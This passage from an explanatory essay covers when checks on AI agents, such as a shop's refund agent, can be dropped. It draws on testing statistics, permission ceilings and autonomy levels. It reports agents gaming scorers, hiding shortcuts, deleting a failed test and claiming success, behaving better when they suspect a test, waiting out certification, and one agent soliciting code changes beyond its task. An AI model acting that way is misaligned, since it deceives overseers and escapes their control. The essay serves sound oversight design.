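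In December 2026, Gray Swan, the security firm behind the injection benchmarks, published a comparison of how often agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

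| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A check that measured only free space would have passed the agent's work.

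The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, but neighbouring models are harder to rank. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to developers.

A model may score low on a test for cheating partly because it recognises the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut, and it did so in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These are tentative results from a few days' work, but they suggest that Fable 5.2 might cheat more often in ordinary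 use than in an obvious test.

The rate also depends on how clearly the task excludes the shortcut. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had an OpenAI Astra model play chess in a test of "your ability". The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts without disclosing it. After Hoang added a definition requiring the moves to come from the model's own thinking, it used the program in none of five attempts. Some of what testers count as cheating may therefore be a reading of an ambiguous instruction, although the model's failure to disclose the chess program is harder to excuse.

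Asking an agent whether it did a task properly is a poor way to check its work. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents also severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent removed a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests.

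Better tests can close some of the gaps. Programmers can hide some test cases from the agent, choose inputs at random, or store the tests where the agent can't change them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes a benchmark with planted shortcuts. Software can detect when an agent takes one, so counting the cheating doesn't depend on a person or a language model spotting it. But an agent may also find shortcuts that nobody planted, which this method doesn't detect.

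Rejecting a cheat doesn't always stop it from spreading, either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. An organization that lets its agents learn from earlier cases should therefore keep rejected work out of the shared record, as well as blocking its effects.

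### Outputs with no complete check

Advice, summaries and designs can't be checked the way a factorization can, by multiplying the factors. An employee can compare each sentence of a one-paragraph summary with the long complaint it summarizes, but to find out whether the summary omits something important, she has to read the whole complaint, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Software can check a warehouse design against fire regulations and the size of the building, but not whether staff will find it convenient. If the shop follows advice to stop selling lamps, it may learn in a year how profits changed, but never what they would have been if it had kept selling them.

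Output is often hard to check because nobody can write down exactly what a good answer is. A second model can review the work, but its judgement may also be wrong. Fluent writing makes checking harder, since a confident summary with an omission reads just like a complete one.

The refund agent's outputs combine facts that software can check with judgements it can't. For example, the agent might read O'Brien's email and write "refund order 4471, 30 euros, item damaged".

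| Part of the output | What the shop can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Order 4471 | The order exists and belongs to the customer's account | Whether she was complaining about this order |
| 30 euros | The amount is no more than she paid, minus earlier refunds | Whether 30 euros is fair for this damage |
| Item damaged | She reported damage, and a photo or carrier's report supports it | Whether the damage is real and happened before delivery |

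O'Brien's broken lamp was in order 4417, but the agent swapped two digits and wrote 4471. If order 4471 belongs to another customer, checking the number against her account catches the mistake every time. If she placed both orders, the number passes that check, and only her email shows which one she meant.

The shop can borrow from certifying algorithms by requiring the agent to attach its evidence. For the order number, the agent would have to copy the sentence of the email that contains it, and simple software would check that the sentence appears there and includes the same number. The agent's 4471 would fail, because O'Brien wrote 4417. The agent could also quote her statement that the lamp arrived broken. That would prove she made the claim, but not that it is true. Even an accurate quotation can mislead if she retracts the statement in the next sentence.

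The shop can't tell from its database whether the lamp was broken on arrival. A carrier may not have noticed the damage, and a customer can photograph a lamp that she dropped herself or generate the picture with AI. If the shop also rewards the agent for closing complaints quickly, the agent could easily score well by marking every item as damaged, without breaking any limit.

The model's alignment makes the most difference where the checks are weakest. Suppose the agent makes 20 errors a day of each of three kinds: excessive refunds, unjustified damage findings and misleading replies. A better-aligned model would make 10 of each. If the payment limit catches every excessive refund, none gets through with either model. If photographs expose half of the unjustified damage findings, the better model reduces the number that get through from 10 to 5. If nobody reads the replies before they go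 out, it reduces the number of misleading ones from 20 to 10. This comparison assumes that each check catches the same share of errors from both models. A model that tries to get around the checks would make more of its errors where they are least likely to be caught, so the advantage of a better-aligned model could be larger.

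## How much evidence would justify dropping a check

An employee who read every reply before it went out would stop many of the misleading ones, but the shop would pay for her time whether or not a reply was wrong. If the model were good enough, paying her would cost more than the errors she prevented. The shop needs more or less evidence before dropping the check depending on what the check costs and how much damage it prevents.

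### When a check pays for itself

Let *p* be the share of outputs that contain a failure, *L* the average loss when a failure gets through, *c* the cost of checking one output, and *d* the share of failures that the check catches. Without the check, the shop loses *pL* per output on average. With it, the shop pays *c* and still loses (1 − *d*)*pL* from the failures that the check misses. The check saves *dpL* and costs *c*, so it is worth keeping as long as

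*p* > *c* / (*dL*).

An employee who costs 20 euros an hour and spends three minutes reviewing each reply costs the shop 1 euro per reply. Her main job is to stop replies that reveal one customer's address and orders to another. If each such leak costs the shop 5,000 euros in compensation, legal advice and lost business, and she catches 80% of them, the review saves money only if the agent would leak data in more than 1 / (0.8 × 5,000), or 1 in 4,000, of its replies.

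Factories have long faced the same choice with the parts they buy. The statistician W. Edwards Deming showed that, under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none, as SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* explains. Inspecting every part is cheaper when the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of a defective one. The formula above gives the same threshold if the inspection is perfect. Deming also assumes that the factory tests every finished product, so bad parts are repaired before they reach a customer. The shop has no such final test, because it can't take a reply back once O'Brien has read it.

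When a system has several checks, only failures that no other check would stop should count towards *d*. If the payment limit already blocks excessive refunds, an employee who also spots them adds nothing to *d*. The cost *c* should include the good replies that she wrongly holds back.

Under this rule, the shop should keep output encoding whatever model it uses. Encoding a reply might cost a millionth of a euro in computing time, and it stops practically every script. If a script that got through cost the shop 1,000 euros, encoding would be worth keeping unless the model produced scripts in fewer than one reply in a billion. At 10,000 emails a day, the shop would need about 800 years of script-free replies to show that the rate was that low. The same reasoning applies to any check that costs almost nothing, so only expensive checks, above all human review, are in question.

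### The rule of three

The shop doesn't know *p* and has to estimate it from trials. If the agent fails on each email with probability *p*, the chance of *n* emails in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. An agent with a failure rate above the bound would produce a clean run this long less than one time in 20. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934.

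The shop needs about 12,000 clean trials to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 4,000, which would take one employee 75 working days at 160 replies a day. Much shorter runs prove very little. Taneja and Weber (2026) calculate in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that ten clean approvals in a row can't exclude a failure rate as high as 25.9%.

If one failure turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the shop needs about 19,000 trials instead of 12,000. It should decide in advance whether to extend the test in this case. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 4,000 emails has a 5% chance of passing the first test. If the shop extends the test to 19,000 emails whenever it sees one failure, that chance rises to about 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it again.

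A good model can also easily fail the test. A model that fails once in 12,000 emails has a third of the allowed failure rate, but only a 37% chance of getting through 12,000 emails without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would have to fail only once in about 114,000 emails.

A shop that cares only about its average costs could drop the check with less evidence. If it starts with no opinion about the failure rate, its best estimate after *n* clean trials is 1/(*n* + 2), which falls below the threshold after about 4,000 emails. The 95% bound requires three times as much evidence, to guard against a lucky run. That caution makes more sense when a loss could close the shop than when the shop could absorb it.

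The size of the loss matters more than anything else in the calculation:

| Loss per failure | Threshold | Clean trials needed | Time to receive that many emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 euros | 1 in 40 | 120 | 17 minutes |
| 5,000 euros | 1 in 4,000 | 12,000 | 29 hours |
| 50 million euros | 1 in 40 million | 120 million | 33 years |

Someone also has to judge whether each trial was clean. At 1 euro per reply, this would cost 120 euros, 12,000 euros and 120 million euros respectively, which is always 2.4 times the loss from a single failure. The shop can reduce that cost by capping the loss. Reducing the loss per failure from 5,000 euros to 50 cuts the evidence needed by a factor of 100, without any improvement to the model.

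The same bound applies to the zero successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios that The Decoder reported for Claude Opus 5 with auto mode. The 95% upper bound is about 2.3%, so up to one scenario in 43 could still have been vulnerable to attackers of that kind. Counting the ten attempts in each scenario as 1,290 separate trials would lower the bound to 0.23%, but attempts on the same scenario have a lot in common. Singh (2026) points out in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that correlated actions do not add independent trials.

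### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

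Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

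Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If she starts with no opinion about the software and it runs for 1,000 hours without failing, she should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. To expect a billion hours with the same confidence, she would have to watch it for a billion hours or start out with a strong belief that it was reliable, in which case very little of her confidence would come from the test.

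Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which programmers reduced a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six versions. At that rate of improvement, they would have needed to remove about 17 bugs to reach the level that aviation requires. Finding the last one would have taken 42 years, even with tests running 1,000 times faster than normal use. The bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later one takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

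Another idea is to combine several unreliable programs. Three teams could write the same program separately, and the system would fail only if at least two of the three gave wrong answers to the same input. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to measure a very low rate directly, which is the original problem. The shop would have the same problem if it used a second language model to review the first one's replies.

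Language models are easier to test than aircraft computers in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant flight computer. A large developer might be able to run a hundred million trials, though the shop might not. Judging the results is harder, because a person or another model has to decide whether each reply was acceptable.

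A developer can also measure rare failures indirectly. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) draws on importance sampling, in which testers sample from an altered model that fails often and then correct for the difference between the two models' probabilities. If the altered model reveals an address in one reply out of ten, and the original is a million times less likely to write each of those replies, the original's failure rate is about one in ten million. The method requires the probabilities that both models assign to the text, which a developer has but a customer usually doesn't. It can also badly underestimate the rate if the original fails in ways that the altered model seldom does.

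Regulators have mostly responded to these limits by asking less of software. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the UK nuclear industry did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it appeared. Designers who needed a lower risk had to use separate safety mechanisms. *Design for Validation* generalises this into the advice that a system's reliability shouldn't depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately. For the shop, that means limiting the damage one bad reply can do, so that the shop never has to prove a failure rate of 1 in 40 million.

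*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes aviation guidance that left out methods of predicting software reliability because their results did not deserve confidence. Regulators instead based certification on good engineering practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini objected that these fall far short of showing that software meets the numerical requirement.

### Evidence besides clean trials

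A safety engineer would consider more than tests. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists formal constraints, monitors that run during operation, fallback procedures and hazard analysis, in which engineers work out in advance how a system could cause harm. Engineers often assemble such evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic made a similar kind of argument in its August risk report.

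A developer's record with earlier models is some evidence about a new one, but less than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. For someone who starts with no opinion about the method, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After nine well-behaved models, the tenth would have a 91% chance of being well behaved. Even that figure holds only if the new model is the same kind of product as the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

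An engineer who improves a trusted machine in small steps, replacing one weak part at a time, can often show that each new part is better and that the rest works as before. This is harder with software, because a fix can introduce a new fault, and harder still with a language model, because retraining can alter its behaviour in areas nobody meant to change.

Proofs offer much stronger support if they cover something small and well defined. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no practical software for which proofs gave nearly complete assurance, though they thought such cases might appear. The code that enforces the shop's payment limit is a good candidate for such a proof. The proof would let the shop stop worrying about excessive refunds, but it wouldn't justify no longer reading replies.

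In principle, the shop can combine these sources using Bayes' rule, which adjusts an earlier belief in light of new evidence. Suppose the previous version of the model handled 100,000 reviewed emails without a failure. If the shop counts 20 of those as one trial of the new version, it starts with the equivalent of 5,000 clean trials and needs only 7,000 more. But the 20-to-one ratio is a guess, and at two to one the shop would need no new trials.

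Littlewood and Strigini similarly conclude that, in general, a good record and a long clean test together justify only modestly more confidence than either alone. Writing out the calculation at least shows which guess the result depends on.

### What has to be true of the trials

**The trials must resemble real use.** A program's reliability depends on how people use it. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. The shop's own emails are therefore its best trials, but they change over time. If 2% of December's emails concerned gifts sent to another address, and the agent revealed private details in 5% of its replies to them, its overall failure rate would be at least 1 in 1,000, four times the threshold. 12,000 clean trials in July would not have revealed the problem.

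Engineers deal with this by defining the conditions in which a system may operate and switching to a safe alternative when those conditions don't hold. Al-Refai and colleagues describe the practice for self-driving vehicles and other critical systems. The shop could stop reviewing replies about broken goods, where it has thousands of clean trials, and keep reviewing replies about gifts.

**Somebody must notice the failures.** An employee who catches 80% of failures will miss a fifth of those during the trial, so the shop needs 15,000 clean trials instead of 12,000. If she caught only 10%, it would need 120,000. The shop can estimate her catch rate by planting replies with known errors among the ones she reads. UK AISI had similar doubts about the monitor it used to detect cheating by AI models, so it checked the monitor against known cases and treated the cheating it found as a minimum. Detection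 can also take months. The fourth of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents dated from January 2026 but was not detected until August.

The count also depends on what the shop calls a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares a strict definition that includes only harmful replies with broader ones that also include incoherent text and failures to refuse. One model, GPT-OSS, produced gibberish 6.1% of the time, which does not count as a failure under the strict definition. A shop that looked only for leaked addresses would record no failures even if customers received gibberish.

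**The model must stay the same.** Littlewood and Strigini point out that even after a repair, nobody can be confident that the repair introduced no new fault until the program has run for a long time. Changing the model is a much larger alteration, as Anthropic found when it upgraded its incident-response agent. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and tools, so adding a paragraph to the refund agent's prompt weakens the old evidence too.

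This makes it harder to collect 12,000 trials. Anthropic released Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 about eight weeks apart, and one employee would need 15 weeks to review enough replies. If the shop moved to each new model on release, she would never finish. The shop could employ more reviewers, or keep using a version it already has the evidence for.

**The errors must be independent.** A faulty batch of lamps might produce ten nearly identical complaints for every distinct one. In the worst case, 12,000 such emails would provide only as much evidence as 1,200 independent ones, and the upper bound would be 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 4,000. Failures in use can also happen together. If the shop changed its returns policy and the agent misread the new version, hundreds of customers might get the same wrong answer on the same day.

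**Dropping a check is justified only if no attacker can choose the inputs.** A failure rate is an average over the emails that happen to arrive. The careless database query from the start of the refund example might handle millions of ordinary names correctly, but an attacker needs only one string that breaks it, and he can send that string every time. Error-free trials on ordinary complaints are therefore evidence about accidental mistakes, but they provide very little evidence about prompt injection.

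### Models that recognise tests

The bound also assumes that a model behaves the same in a trial as in use. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This may not have changed its behavior, but in the worst case it behaved well in those runs only because it suspected a test, and only the other 4% are evidence about ordinary use. If the same were true of the shop's 12,000 clean trials, only 480 would count, and the upper bound would rise from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 160.

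The true effect lies somewhere between none and this worst case, but published results don't show where. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model connected awareness of being tested with a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

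A model can recognize a test without saying so, so testers can't solve the problem by discarding the runs in which it mentions one. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*.

A model that suspects a test has a reason to behave well, so a clean result is weaker evidence. Harmful behaviour loses less of its value as evidence, even if the model wrote that everything was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, partly because Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets weren't real.

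How much a trial can show also depends on the kind of failure. A model that swaps two digits in an order number will probably do so whether or not it suspects a test, so trials are good evidence about accidental errors. They are much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden goals, since a model that had them would have the most to gain from passing. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators must allow for systems that understand their situation and reason strategically, and that game theory can help them design better tests.

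Singh proves how far this problem extends. His adversary can interfere with a system, sees when an evaluator certifies it as safe, and does nothing until then. If the evaluator can't withdraw the certificate and nobody inspects the system afterwards, no finite test can exclude such an adversary. The average number of extra failures is at least

*H*(*v* − *p*)(1 − *γ*),

where *H* is the number of uninspected trials after certification, *v* the failure rate under attack, *p* the normal failure rate, and 1 − *γ* the minimum chance that an unattacked system gets its certificate. With 10,000 unreviewed emails, a failure rate of 2% under attack, a negligible normal rate and a 95% chance of certification, this comes to about 190 extra failures. A stricter test doesn't reduce the number as long as good systems still pass it equally often.

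Singh's adversary is an outsider who tampers with what an agent reads, but the reasoning also applies to a model that behaves well until the checks stop. That strategy fails if inspection continues and the evaluator can withdraw the certificate. In one of Singh's experiments, a continuous monitor that could revoke permission reduced violations from 12 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities. One drawback was that the agent carried out fewer tasks.

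### Which checks can go

Applied to the refund agent, the rule and the limits of testing lead to different answers for different checks:

| Check | Evidence that would justify dropping it |
|---|---|
| Encoding and parameterised queries | None that the shop could realistically collect, since they cost almost nothing and attackers choose the inputs |
| Limits on refunds | None, for the same reasons, and because they keep the loss per failure small |
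| Human review where a failure costs about 50 euros | About 150 clean reviews of the same kind of complaint, with the same model |
| Human review where a failure costs about 5,000 euros | About 15,000 clean reviews on the same terms, followed by random checks |
| Human approval where a failure could cost millions | No feasible number of trials, so the shop would first have to reduce the possible loss |

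The figures for human review allow for an employee who misses a fifth of the failures, but they cover only accidental errors. If an attacker could cause the same loss with a hidden note, the shop would need another safeguard against such an attack before it stopped reviewing.

After 15,000 clean reviews, the shop could reduce its checks gradually, reading a random 20% of replies and later 5%, and return to full review if a failure appears or the model changes. By Deming's reasoning, partial inspection is never the cheapest policy when the failure rate is known and stable. The shop's failure rate is neither, so it is worth paying for a sample to detect a rise.

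Random selection also reduces the problem of test awareness. The emails come from real customers, and ordinary software can choose which replies to hold for review after the agent has written them, so the agent can't behave well only on the replies that someone will read. The shop can also review suspicious replies, but it should leave them out of the estimate because they are more likely than average to contain errors.

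How many replies to sample depends on how many failures the shop can tolerate before it notices a problem. If it reviews a share *s* of replies and the reviewer catches a share *d* of the failures she sees, an average of 1/(*sd*) failures will occur by the time she catches one, including that one. With a 5% sample and a reviewer who catches 80%, that is 25 failures, or about 125,000 euros at 5,000 euros each. With a 20% sample, it is about six failures and 31,000 euros. A higher failure rate makes the first catch come sooner but doesn't change these averages. Reviewing 5% of replies costs 500 euros a day, reviewing 20% costs 2,000, and reviewing all of them costs 10,000. If a single failure could cost 50 million euros, even a 20% sample would be far too small, and an employee would still have to approve in advance any action that could cause one.

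## Permissions that depend on measured performance

After 15,000 clean reviews, the shop could let the agent issue refunds without approval or raise the limit on each refund, in addition to reading fewer replies. Wider permissions call for more caution than lighter review does, because they let the agent do things it has never done. For example, an agent that has issued thousands of 20-euro refunds has no record on refunds of 200 euros.

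### Ability, tools and authority

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's competence, affordances and authority. Competence is what the agent can work out or plan. Affordances are the actions its harness offers, such as a refund tool. Authority is the set of effects the surrounding system permits. The refund agent's model may be able to work out how to close a customer's account, and the harness may offer a general tool for editing accounts, but the agent can't close the account if its database login is read-only. Replacing the model with a better one increases the agent's competence without changing its authority.

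*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses a similar distinction in a five-level scale of autonomy. The levels reflect how much accountability an organisation will accept for an agent, regardless of what the agent can do. They run from "hands on", where people call the agent for each task, to "mind off". Most real applications are expected to stay within the lowest three levels, where people at least watch the agent work.

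Clinton advises companies to remove dangerous actions from an agent's tool list. If a company's worst fear is that an agent will delete the production database, the agent shouldn't have a delete action. He adds that this works less well for agents with a browser or a command line, because they can get the same result in other ways. Taking away the refund tool would achieve little if the agent could run any command with the shop's payment credentials.

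### A ceiling that no record can raise

Many companies expand an agent's permissions as it performs well. Zhang and Zhang accept this as long as performance can't raise the final limit. In their design, the user who grants the authority also fixes a ceiling *B*, the largest set of effects the agent may ever cause under that grant. The agent starts with some smaller set. Software may later propose a different one, and a monitor outside the agent's control then computes the active authority *P*:

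*P* = *P*(proposed) ∩ *B*.

The intersection contains only the effects in both sets. The system may reduce the agent's authority at any time. It may expand that authority, or exchange one permission for another, only with evidence of a kind the grant specifies. Only a new grant from the user can change *B*.

Suppose the shop's ceiling allows refunds of up to 50 euros on the sender's own orders, and the agent may currently issue up to 20. After an excellent month, the software proposes raising the limit to 80 euros and letting the agent change delivery addresses. The agent's limit rises only to 50 euros, and it still may not change addresses, because the ceiling applies however well the agent performs.

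Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to an agent can take its effects beyond the ceilings that users have issued. They call this non-amplification, and the short version of the proof takes one line. Let *Req*(*a*) be the effects that the monitor believes action *a* will have, and *Eff*(*a*) the effects it really has. For every action that the monitor allows,

*Eff*(*a*) ⊆ *Req*(*a*) ⊆ *P* ⊆ *B*.

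The proof depends on four assumptions:

- **Every protected effect passes through the monitor.** This fails if the agent finds a script that contacts the payment service directly.
- **No action does more than the monitor believes.** Zhang and Zhang describe a coding agent that may run tests but not use the network. Its harness loads a network tool without informing the monitor, and the agent runs a test whose output goes to a remote server. The monitor sees a permitted test and allows it, as often as the agent repeats it.
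- **Delegated authority stays within the ceiling.** *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) gives a suitable rule, that an agent handing on part of a task should pass on only the permissions which that part requires.
- **The agent can't alter the monitor.** A refund agent that could edit the payment service's settings would have no ceiling.

None of these assumptions concerns the model's skill or goals, so the result covers a hostile model as well as a clumsy one. It also doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will do. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, prove that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever break its permissions. Such a program could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible because no program can determine whether every other program ever stops. Their proof rules out only certifying every agent beforehand.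 A monitor can still block a forbidden action when an agent requests it, so the proof doesn't establish their conclusion that fixed permissions can't govern such agents.

The guarantee does not restrict what an agent does below the ceiling, so an agent with a 50-euro limit could refund 50 euros to everyone who asks. Zhang and Zhang also consider effects one at a time, so an agent that may read addresses and send emails could combine the two and leak the addresses. They offer no general method for choosing the ceiling *B*, which must be low enough to keep the guarantee from being weak but high enough to avoid interrupting useful work.

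Shi and colleagues would instead decide each action by comparing trust with risk. They calculate trust by multiplying confidence in the agent's information by confidence in its plan, then divide it by the risk of the action. With invented confidence scores of 0.9 and 0.8, trust is 0.72. A small refund with a risk of 0.3 gives a ratio of 2.4, a larger one with a risk of 0.6 gives 1.2, and a very large one with a risk of 0.9 gives 0.8. If the thresholds were 2 and 1, the system would issue the small refund, ask an employee about the larger one and refuse the very large one.

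This rule adapts faster than a fixed permission because a suspicious email lowers the score immediately. But someone has to produce the scores, and an attacker can raise them by writing a convincing email. The shop could use such a score below a ceiling, where an attacker who manipulated it would gain at most *B*.

### Reliability and resistance to attack

A clean record on ordinary complaints is evidence that the agent is reliable, but only weak evidence that it will resist hidden instructions. If promotion depends on this record, an attacker who already influences the agent, perhaps through a false note in its stored memory, can also let it behave well until the shop promotes it.

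The agent may also produce the evidence for its own promotion. A coding agent writes and runs many of the tests that its work has to pass, and a support agent closes the complaints that count as its successes. Zhang and Zhang prove that if an agent can meet every promotion condition through its own conduct, the guaranteed limit is the highest level it could reach, whatever level it holds today. If the refund agent can raise its own limit from 20 euros to 50 in this way, the shop should plan for losses as though the limit were already 50.

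A promotion rule can give a stronger guarantee only if it requires something the agent can't produce, such as a manager's signature or an independent audit. Without such a requirement, the rule is still useful because it reduces expected losses from honest mistakes. It can even rely on weak evidence, because a faked record can at worst raise the agent to the ceiling on its permissions.

Unlike an AI agent, an employee who earns a higher spending limit could lose her job or face prosecution for abusing it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes this comparison and argues that such institutional controls don't transfer directly to software. It proposes that an agent should keep its authority only while current evidence and operating conditions justify it.

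Without an expiry rule, an agent's authority tends to rise to the maximum and stay there, because good results accumulate and nothing cancels them. Zhang and Zhang suggest withdrawing any permission that the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. This reduces the harm an error could typically do, but it doesn't lower the guaranteed limit on that harm, because the agent could regain the permission the same way it first earned it.

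### When the agent changes

In Zhang and Zhang's design, a grant also lists the kinds of change that won't suspend it. Any other change will, even if every effect would remain below the ceiling. For example, the shop might accept updates to its returns policy but not a switch to another company's model. The switch would suspend the grant because the shop approved a different model, even though the new one couldn't issue larger refunds.

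The changes to watch for include new models, new tools, new sub-agents, weaker checks around the agent, and the agent starting to treat an old email as a standing instruction. The agent's task can also become more consequential even if no component changes, as when a coding agent finishes testing its code and starts to publish it.

Anthropic's incident-response agent, which asked another agent for a fix after its model changed, is a useful case because Anthropic had assessed its risks beforehand. Clinton describes four questions that his team asks about every proposed agent:

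| Question | Answer for the incident-response agent |
|---|---|
| What untrusted content does it take in? | None, since it read only internal logs and internal chat |
| What actions can it take, and on whose behalf? | It could read widely, but write only chat messages and new documents |
| How much damage could it do if misaligned? | At worst, it would post mildly sensitive log lines in a restricted channel |
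| What can staff observe? | Every action, through the company's security monitoring |

The answer about damage was incomplete because chat messages could also reach an agent that wrote code. An agent allowed to send messages could therefore ask for code changes. The older Claude Opus 4 had apparently never done this. Opus 4.5 did it during an incident, after reasoning that it had finished its assigned work and that no human had arrived. Clinton's revised worst case was that someone's production log line would end up in an uploaded code change, which is still mild. He concludes that limits on an agent's access and actions should not depend on beliefs about what the current model can do.

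A ceiling on the first agent alone would not have prevented this. If the coding agent acted under its own grant, the code change fell within that grant, and Zhang and Zhang's theorem guarantees only that each effect falls within some ceiling. A shop whose refund agent can message a warehouse agent therefore has to consider what the warehouse agent would do at the refund agent's request.

The case also shows that a model's record is little guide to how a later version will behave. Even a year of logs in which Opus 4 never contacted another agent would not have helped the shop predict what Opus 4.5 did. The new behaviour came from greater ability, so an upgrade can make a record obsolete even when the new model is better in every respect the shop measured. The limits on the agent's actions still applied after the upgrade because they did not depend on the model.

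### Three ladders

Three proposals from autumn 2026 divide autonomy into levels. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) covers company work in general, and *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) covers coding agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) is for banks and their supervisors. Hsu once led the US regulator of national banks.

| | Larsen and Moghaddam | Khan and K S | Hsu and colleagues |
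|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Shadow, assist, autonomous-sampled, full | L0 (suggests code) to L4 (merges and deploys unattended) | T0 (no actions) to T4 (no approval at the time of action) |
| What counts as evidence | Left open, apart from severe regressions | Independent checks of finished work | Minimum test results, working controls and approval logs |
| Who may raise a level | Only a person | The agent qualifies by meeting set targets | The institution, through a new claim signed by a named owner |
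| What lowers it | Software, after a severe regression | A measure crossing its threshold | Expiry, or a listed change, voids the claim |
| Trial in use | None | Measurements from 45 real sessions, but no enforcement of levels | None, with pilots planned |

Larsen and Moghaddam's scheme has four levels of autonomy. At the first, called shadow, an agent drafts actions that nobody carries out. At the second, a person approves each draft. At the third, the agent acts alone while people check a sample, and at the fourth it acts freely, subject to later audit. Each skill has its own level, so a sales agent might assess new customers with full autonomy but only draft contract terms. Refunds above a threshold always need approval. Agents may revise a skill's instructions but not its level, which is recorded in the same file.

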